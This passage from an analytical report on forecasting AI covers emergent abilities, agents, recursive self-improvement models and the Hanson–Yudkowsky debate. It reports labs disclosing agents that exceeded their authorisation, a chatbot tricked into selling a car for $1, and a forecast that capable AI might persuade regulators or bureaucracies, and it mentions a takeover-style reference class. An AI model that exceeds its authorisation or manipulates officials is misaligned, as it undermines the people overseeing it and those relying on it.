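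Steinhardt's evidence about AI itself came from four episodes. Cheaper storage made learning from data practical in the 1990s, and cheaper computation made deep neural networks practical around 2015. In 2020 GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. In 2021 researchers found networks that suddenly began to solve new problems long after they had mastered their training examples. Because the intervals between these episodes were shrinking, Steinhardt expected trends to break more and more often.

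He admitted in an appendix, *More Is Different in Other Domains*, that extrapolating from four cases is "pretty sketchy", and he relied partly on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology. This is a reference-class argument, but it is hard to get a base rate from it because nobody keeps a list of the cases in which an increase in quantity brought no qualitative change, as is usually true of a bigger spreadsheet. The first two of his four cases also concern what was practical for researchers to try, rather than abilities that a model gained unexpectedly.

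*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability emergent because it appears suddenly, and others because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. An unplanned ability makes AI different from ordinary software even if it grows slowly. Sudden abilities are a separate problem for forecasters, who get little warning of them.

### Are the sudden jumps real?

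In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time.

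| Chance that each step succeeds | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that improves steadily at each step of a long task will seem to make no progress on the whole task for a long time and then to master it quickly. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

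Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the digits of an answer. They suppose that a model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, falls smoothly as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The model then gets one digit right with probability e^(−(N/c)^α), and all L digits right with that probability raised to the power L. Both probabilities rise smoothly with N, but when L is large, the second rises later and looks more abrupt.

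"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 and its successors. When four-digit additions were marked simply right or wrong, scores jumped as the models got larger, but when the wrong digits in the same answers were counted, scores improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a mark only if the model ranks the correct option first. The 92% would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those two rules.

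Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they didn't think it explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by rescoring one family of models with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct option, and the jumps disappeared. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on the exam questions in MMLU, even the Brier score began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

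More recent experiments suggest that both sides missed the role of chance. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of each size on the addition task from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, some of the networks had learned to add longer numbers and others hadn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size because of the cost, so they would see a sudden jump at whatever size their run happened to succeed. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule didn't create them.

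Zhao and colleagues retrained a real language model 80 times, each time after replacing part of it with random weights, and found a similar split. But on MMLU, the two groups of retrained models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in multiple-choice form, a less interesting ability than knowing the answers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps. They tested language models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size, on the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but at unpredictable points in training, and some of the smaller models never did. In one run they examined closely, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model.

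The jump came when the model learned a new pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Copying this pattern into the version saved just before the jump produced most of the improvement. This is good evidence that some jumps reflect real changes inside a model. But GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest of these models, and continuing a sequence is a much simpler task than writing a program.

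Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. Even a jump that comes from the scoring rule can matter, because a client can't use a tax return with one wrong step in ten. A forecaster can predict such a jump by measuring success on individual steps. When success depends on chance, the forecast should be the probability that a model of a given size will have the ability.

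Neither approach yet gives reliable predictions for large models. A later paper by Schaeffer and other researchers, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), contrasts the predictable fall in training loss with the much less predictable growth of particular abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting such abilities reliably as a challenge. Barez and colleagues report one method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That range is short, given that Google trained its 2022 model PaLM with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

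Someone who expects developers to add every function on purpose may assume that a list of AI's current abilities shows the limits of what it can do, as readers of Andrew Ng's 2016 table could have done. But people can also use emergence to justify any prediction. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models couldn't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". If forecasters treat failure at a task as a sign of future success, no test result can count against their forecast.

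### Finding and fixing faults

When an accounting program miscalculates a tax, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and test that everything else still works. Programmers can fix the ordinary code around an AI model in the same way, but they can't trace a bad answer from the model itself to a faulty line. Developers can instead train the model further on better answers, change its standing instructions or block certain outputs. Any of these may stop the bad answer in the cases they test, but they can't easily tell whether it will return in others.

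Barez and colleagues give examples of how hard such repairs are. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but this may only suppress the answers without removing the knowledge. Removing the relevant texts before training seems to work better. In one experiment, models trained without texts about biological hazards never acquired the knowledge, and it was difficult to add later. But removing texts this way requires training a new model, and nobody knows whether the method would stay effective and affordable for the largest ones. Removing data can also have side effects. In another experiment, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

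A forecaster who thinks of an AI system's mistakes as bugs will expect each release to have fewer of them, until a hospital or a bank can rely on it. That may take longer than it would with ordinary software. But a weakness that nobody knows how to repair may still disappear. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later beat chance without that change, mainly because it was larger.

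### Acting towards a goal

Ordinary software can act without waiting for a user. A heating controller turns on the heating at night, and a trading program buys shares in a fraction of a second, but programmers decided in advance what each would do and when. An AI **agent** instead receives a goal, such as finding out why a website is slow and fixing it. The language model writes a command, perhaps to open a record of recent errors. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the process reaches a limit.

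If one repair fails, the agent can try another. Its behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that each step depends on the result it is supposed to reach and no programmer chose the steps, whether or not the agent wants anything. Agents can now work for hours without help. They can write and test programs, gather information from many websites into a report, and divide a job among other agents. Manheim criticises the comparison of AI to software, but even his 2024 follow-up was describing the AI of its day when it called AI "non-agentic". That description was reasonable when most people knew AI as a chatbot.

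In 2026, laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. People who delegate a task to an agent therefore can't assume that it will do only what the request covers, as they could with a spreadsheet.

Forecasters who expect AI to act only when told will estimate its effects from the time people spend using it. Hours of use are a good measure of how far chatbots have changed work, but they don't capture most of what an agent does, because someone may spend two minutes giving an agent a task that takes it all night. As agents spread, forecasters will have to count the work agents complete separately from the hours people spend with them.

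Small error rates can also make an agent unreliable on long jobs, so treating it as a tireless employee would be a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice and correct some mistakes. A forecast depends heavily on how often they do so, and a short demonstration provides little evidence of that.

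### The software around the model

AI still reaches most people as a software product, and one reader of Manheim's essay argued that this keeps conventional engineering relevant. Engineers expect every component to fail sometimes and design around it. A vehicle may have two steering motors with separate controllers and power supplies, so it can still steer if one fails. Similarly, engineers can have several models check each other's output, or write an ordinary program that applies the brakes when a model's confidence is low.

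The same reader mentioned a chatbot that people had tricked into selling a car for $1. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected any price below a minimum, without any repair to the chatbot itself.

The reply is strongest when the model has only a few permitted actions, such as steering and braking. It is weaker for an agent that is useful because it can run almost any command, since engineers can't write a rule for every command. Duplicate models also provide less protection than duplicate motors if developers trained them on similar data, because the models may make the same mistake at the same time. Manheim answered that these methods constrain an AI system without controlling it, and that factories use similar methods to reduce variation in the work of people, who aren't software either.

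Like ordinary software, an AI model can be copied cheaply and updated instantly, regardless of how developers made it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it before release, restrict who uses it, and withdraw it. Customers can hold the company to a contract, and courts may hold it liable for harm. But once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer restrict access, because anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further. Testing proves less than it does for a short program, since a good score shows only how often the model succeeded on cases like those in the test.

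Most of the expectations about ordinary software that still hold for AI concern how it reaches users and who is responsible for it. The history of office software can therefore help a forecaster estimate how quickly firms will buy AI and what regulators will be able to demand of its sellers, but it is much less useful for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

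## What changes if a technology can do research and other human work?

Electric motors powered factory machines, but people still tended the machines, and engineers had to work out how to build factories without drive shafts. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic, but an accountant still decides what to calculate. In both cases, people moved to tasks the new technology couldn't do and kept doing nearly all of the inventing. Expecting AI to follow this pattern means assuming that such tasks will remain and that inventors will still be human. Current AI is consistent with both assumptions, but an AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would not be.

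### What the old pattern depended on

Workers could move to other tasks because each past machine could do only a narrow range of them. If AI could do almost any cognitive task, it could also do most of the new office jobs that a growing economy creates. People would keep cognitive jobs where they were cheaper than AI or where customers wanted a person. Otherwise they would have to move to physical work.

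A capable enough AI could also weaken one cause of slow diffusion by doing much of the work of reorganising a firm to use it. Managers would still have to agree to the changes, and staff would have to get used to them.

The supply of workers could also grow much faster, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, because a company that has trained one model can immediately copy it. Eth and Davidson (2025) write in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the computing power used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as developers train with more computing power. With 100 times as much, they would typically train a model about ten times as large. Each copy would need ten times as much computing power to run, so the hardware that trained the larger model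 could run ten times as many copies as before. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

A million copies of an AI may do less research than a million people. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. With the same hardware, companies can run each copy faster only by running fewer copies. Copies of one model would probably also produce similar ideas and overlook similar things, so they would add less variety than the same number of people.

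Copying matters most in AI research itself, because if AI does the research, every improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the research staff. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but a better chip did not increase the number of engineers.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Whether this feedback makes progress faster and faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is usually written as:

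dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

A is the level of AI software. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. It is higher when existing software helps researchers find improvements, and lower when they have already found the easy ones.

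Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^λ · A^(φ−1). If φ is 0.2 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 43%. A field therefore needs more and more researchers to keep the growth rate constant.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so it rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than 1.

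If φ is 0.2 and λ is 0.6, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 13%. If λ is 1 instead, the exponent is +0.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%. After ten doublings, the growth rate is a quarter of its original value in the first case and four times that value in the second. Full automation of research therefore isn't enough for an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines.

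Eth and Davidson illustrate the same point by counting research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. The times in this second series add up to eight months, so the model implies infinite progress by then. Since that is impossible, some limit missing from the model would have to slow progress first.

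Progress that slows down can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson combine λ and φ into one number, the return to research, which is λ/(1−φ) in the notation used here. For φ below 1, it exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. They suppose that the return is 0.7 and that AI software becomes twice as good in the first month after AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take longer each time, at 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. That thirtyfold gain depends on the one-month starting point, which is their guess.

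### What researchers have estimated

Researchers have to infer λ and φ from how fast a field progressed and how fast its research effort grew. Progress and effort often rise together so closely that the data can't separate the two exponents. The return to research is easier to estimate, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does so for five kinds of software and for the American economy.

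| Field | Return to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| American economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |

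The ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for logic problems lies wholly above 1. For the four fields with ranges, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for overall progress and measured research effort by counting paper authors. Chess has the best data, and there they could estimate the exponents separately, with λ at about 0.39 and φ at about 0.52. If AI did all the research in a field with those exponents, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by about 6%. But the estimated return isn't far enough below 1 to rule out acceleration, and a cruder method applied to the same data gives a return of 2.4.

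Researchers' computing power was also growing, which is a problem for all the software estimates. If part of the progress came from bigger experiments, attributing all of it to extra researchers overstates the return. An AI limited to a fixed stock of chips would then do worse than the table suggests.

Forecasters still use these numbers because they have no better ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses a return of 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues' work. For technology in the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that λ is 0.75 and φ is −1.4, which gives a return of about 0.31. In the long run, technology then advances less than a third as fast as research effort grows. AI software could therefore keep accelerating, while other technology would need an enormous increase in research to speed up even moderately.

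A summary posted under Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) describes the evidence for accelerating returns as suggestive but highly uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues propose one such experiment, in which AI companies would randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power. They admit this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much it would help to double either one.

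### The part that doesn't speed up

The basic model treats research as one kind of work, all of which AI can do, but real projects have parts that AI may not speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes eight days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

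| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Someone who thinks AI will be extremely fast but do only 80% of the work should expect much less acceleration than someone who thinks it will do 99%.

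The share of work left to people need not stay the same size. Eth and Davidson note that if AI took over 95% of the tasks in AI research, all the human researchers could work on the other 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort. People have long moved to work that machines can't do, and here that would help speed up AI development. But it works only if extra people can shorten the remaining tasks. Extra people can divide up a backlog of code to review, but can't make a two-month training run finish in three days.

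Experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers with the same chips would have to wait their turn or choose experiments more carefully. A study of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

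In the equation, such a shortage weakens the link between A and R. In the accelerating case, with φ at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling of A raised the growth rate by 15%. If research effort grows only with the square root of A, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.3), and each doubling of A cuts it by about 19%.

Eth and Davidson answer that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less computing power, so fixed hardware can run more of them over time. That helps less if researchers must test ideas on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If improvements help mainly at large scale, AI progress could stall when computing power stops growing, however many researchers there are.

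Computing power is still growing, because better AI earns more money, which companies spend on more chips. But this second feedback loop is slower because it depends on chip factories, power stations and building sites. It also depends on local consent. In the first three months of 2026, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects after local opposition.

Outside AI research, a larger share of the work is physical. Robots might eventually take over building and repair work, and AI might design them, but some delays don't come from a shortage of workers. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether AI could speed up a slow step or whether the step has to take that long.

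### What AI does in AI research today

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The company reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

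Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported all three figures itself, and it qualifies two of them. It says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold. Its staff also have more code to check, and human review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research towards a fixed goal. In one test, the model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, a group of Claude agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents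 closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Claude's judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but these results don't show that they choose research directions better than Anthropic's staff.

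Cunningham and colleagues used the reported fourfold gain to check whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, and they assume an equal improvement in algorithms adds the same amount. Progress would then accelerate by itself only if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).

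Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. If the gain since then is fourfold, each point has added about 9%. A twofold gain would mean only about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is still below the threshold, but they think each point now adds more than it used to and don't rule out that the feedback will soon pass it.

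The threshold is itself uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their calculation, with the rest unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a true fourfold gain would exceed. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies' research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return may be lower and the threshold higher.

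In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed target. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

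The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

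Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor both co-wrote the study, so it comes from one side of the dispute about self-improvement, just as Anthropic's figures come from a company with an interest in the result. Kirgis and colleagues have published the expert reviews and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their method avoids a weakness of testing AI through ordinary peer review, where a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted.

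The two sets of results agree more than the conclusions drawn from them do. In both, AI is very good at carrying out research and less good at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because great ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at a more ordinary part of research, noticing that an approach wasn't working and starting again.

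Much therefore depends on how much of their research AI developers can turn into tasks with an automatic score. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities of this kind, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Acceleration could also come in spurts. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress has to come from elsewhere.

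### The dispute over self-improvement

In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project called recursive self-improvement the two sides' biggest disagreement. It expected AI to start improving itself recursively within two to ten years, and to eventually become capable enough as a result to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. For instance, it suggested that highly capable AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

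Both sides expect the change to be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI development already relies heavily on AI and will probably become more automated bit by bit, which is compatible with the smooth but steepening curve that Alexander expects.

They do disagree about whether more research means more progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If AI research works the same way, λ is well below 1. Human researchers may crowd around popular ideas partly because their careers depend on it. AI researchers would have no careers to protect, but if they were all copies of a few models, they might crowd around the same ideas even more.

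Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that better design can't remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Someone has to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn whether it works, and they think societies probably won't and shouldn't allow such experiments to multiply quickly. The AI Futures Project answers that some people learn a great deal about society from reading and conversation, and that a better learner could learn more from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT already has each day. Those conversations may show how people behave now, but they are a poorer guide to the effects of an untried drug or policy.

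The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on better software continuing to increase research effort fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, despite limited computing power and slow experiments. For this to change the world rapidly, very capable AI must also be able to get around the limits outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends on those limits holding however capable AI becomes.

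Suppose an AI could design a thousand promising drugs in a week. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, patients would still wait years for most of them, because regulators require trials and trials take time. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI would find quicker ways to show that a drug is safe, or persuade regulators to accept less evidence. Past drug approvals show how long regulators have taken with human applicants and human methods. They are good evidence of how long approval will take over the next few years, but much weaker evidence of how long it would take for an applicant that could do most of the regulator's own work.

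## Which past cases are comparable with advanced AI?

Someone forecasting AI could consult records of drug approvals, factory motors or curriculum projects. Kahneman's team could choose a record easily because Fox knew of other teams writing the same sort of textbook. Forecasters have no list of other advanced AIs, so they have to decide which past cases are similar enough, and that decision can change the forecast more than any later calculation.

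Choosing comparable past cases raises the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and that the data don't determine which class is right. Suppose a fifty-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. If smokers of his age die within ten years twice as often as average, and marathon runners half as often, the two base rates differ fourfold. An insurer could look up marathon runners who smoke, but there are few of them, and if the class is narrowed further to people with his job and diet, eventually only he is left.

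An insurer with thousands of customers can check which groupings have predicted deaths best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. Advanced AI is a single case, so forecasters have to argue for the reference class they choose.

### Four proposed classes

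| Reference class | Past cases | What it predicts for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, computers, the internet | Decades of adoption, and perhaps one extra percentage point of growth a year |
| Failed technology predictions | Simon's machines that could do any work, Musk's driverless taxis | Advanced AI will arrive later than its builders expect |
| Jumps in economic growth | Farming, industry | The economy will double in weeks or months |
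| The appearance of humans among other species | Humans, and perhaps the first living things | The most capable kind of agent will decide what happens to the others |

"Failed technology predictions" is a poor reference class because its failure rate is 100% by definition. A fair class would contain all predictions about a given kind of technology. For AI, it would include the 2021 forecasts that scores on competition mathematics would rise much more slowly than they did.

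The class "general-purpose technology" has a milder form of the same fault. Economists usually apply the label after a technology has spread through the economy, so the class leaves out inventions that people expected to spread but that didn't. Forecasts based on it may therefore overstate how much AI will eventually do.

Some of these classes are compatible because they answer different questions. AI could arrive late, as the record of past predictions suggests, and still end up in control, as humans did. But general-purpose technologies and growth jumps lead to conflicting growth forecasts, even though the industrial revolution belongs to both classes. Narayanan compares AI with the industrial revolution to argue that change will take decades, while the economist Robin Hanson uses it to argue that growth could become hundreds of times faster.

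### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

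Hanson divides the past into long periods of steady growth, each of which ended when a faster mode of growth began with little warning. He counts perhaps four such modes, which began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded that another was perhaps overdue already, and would be substantially overdue in a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month.

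By a rough calculation from his dates, another transition looks due. The period from animal brains to humans was about 300 times as long as the period from humans to farming, which was about 200 times as long as the period from farming to industry. If the industrial period had been shorter than the farming period by a similar factor, it would have lasted only 30 to 50 years.

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every month implies about 4,000-fold growth in a year, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's 30%. His forecast and Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 points both come from precedent, so staying close to history doesn't guarantee a moderate forecast.

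Hanson's series is short, and which shifts belong in it is debatable. A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more than four, including the evolution of multicellular life. Adding shifts would change the intervals between them and therefore the forecast. Hanson had also reached a later date by a different method. In a 1998 article on the supply and demand of investment capital, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he wrote that historical trends suggested a switch to fast growth in roughly another 150 years.

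In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he warned that his theory was less accurate and less testable than one in the physical sciences. During the debate, he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### Does similarity survive a change of cause?

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide to some problems. When a project resembles many others, as writing a textbook does, people are too optimistic about their own plans and should rely instead on how similar projects turned out. When engineers understand every part of a system, they can calculate a new result, such as the path of the first moon rocket. But he thought neither method works when the causes have changed. In his view, the best anyone can do then is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions only where the argument is very one-sided.

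His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He argued that progress should speed up if minds that think a million times faster take over the engineering, and that a forecaster who simply extends the old trend ignores what caused it. He wouldn't say how much faster progress should be, or whether the new trend would even be exponential.

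Yudkowsky thought the first self-copying molecule was history's one clear example of such a break. For billions of years, stars and planets had formed without passing on whatever made them last. The molecule made copies of itself with errors, and some of those errors made the copies better at copying themselves. An observer who knew only the earlier universe could not have predicted squirrels by extending a trend or by comparing the molecule with anything earlier. Yudkowsky admitted that he probably wouldn't have predicted them either, so the example shows that precedent can fail completely, but not that reasoning about causes would have succeeded.

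Hanson replied that every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, so the choice isn't between shallow comparisons and deep causes. Which features matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's length and conductivity matter if we want to know whether it is dangerous to hold up in a thunderstorm, while its mass and volume matter if we want to estimate the cost of transporting it. For a system that uses its abilities to improve them, Hanson thought the relevant features were the ones growth economists use, because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few other people had tried.

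Yudkowsky answered that we know which features of a hammer matter because we already understand what will happen to it. Mass and volume aren't quite enough to predict how easy something is to carry, for instance, since a thin ten-foot pin has little of either but is very awkward. People notice this by picturing the pin and the toolbox, which is reasoning about causes. He also objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category nearly decided the argument in advance.

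Hanson's best single case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, although this had looked like the best chance for self-improvement to carry a small group far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small group of AIs should be an exception.

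Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting" because a better computer mouse doesn't change its users' brains, whereas an AI that improves itself changes the thing doing the improving. He expected this feedback to produce a curve of improvement that was either flat or explosive, depending on whether it passed a threshold.

Later work gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. The Jones model, in which the speed of progress depends on research effort and past progress, comes from the literature Hanson recommended. When AI does all the research, the model has a threshold at λ + φ = 1, much like the one Yudkowsky described. Neither man's general argument could show which side of the threshold AI would be on, and the estimates still don't settle it.

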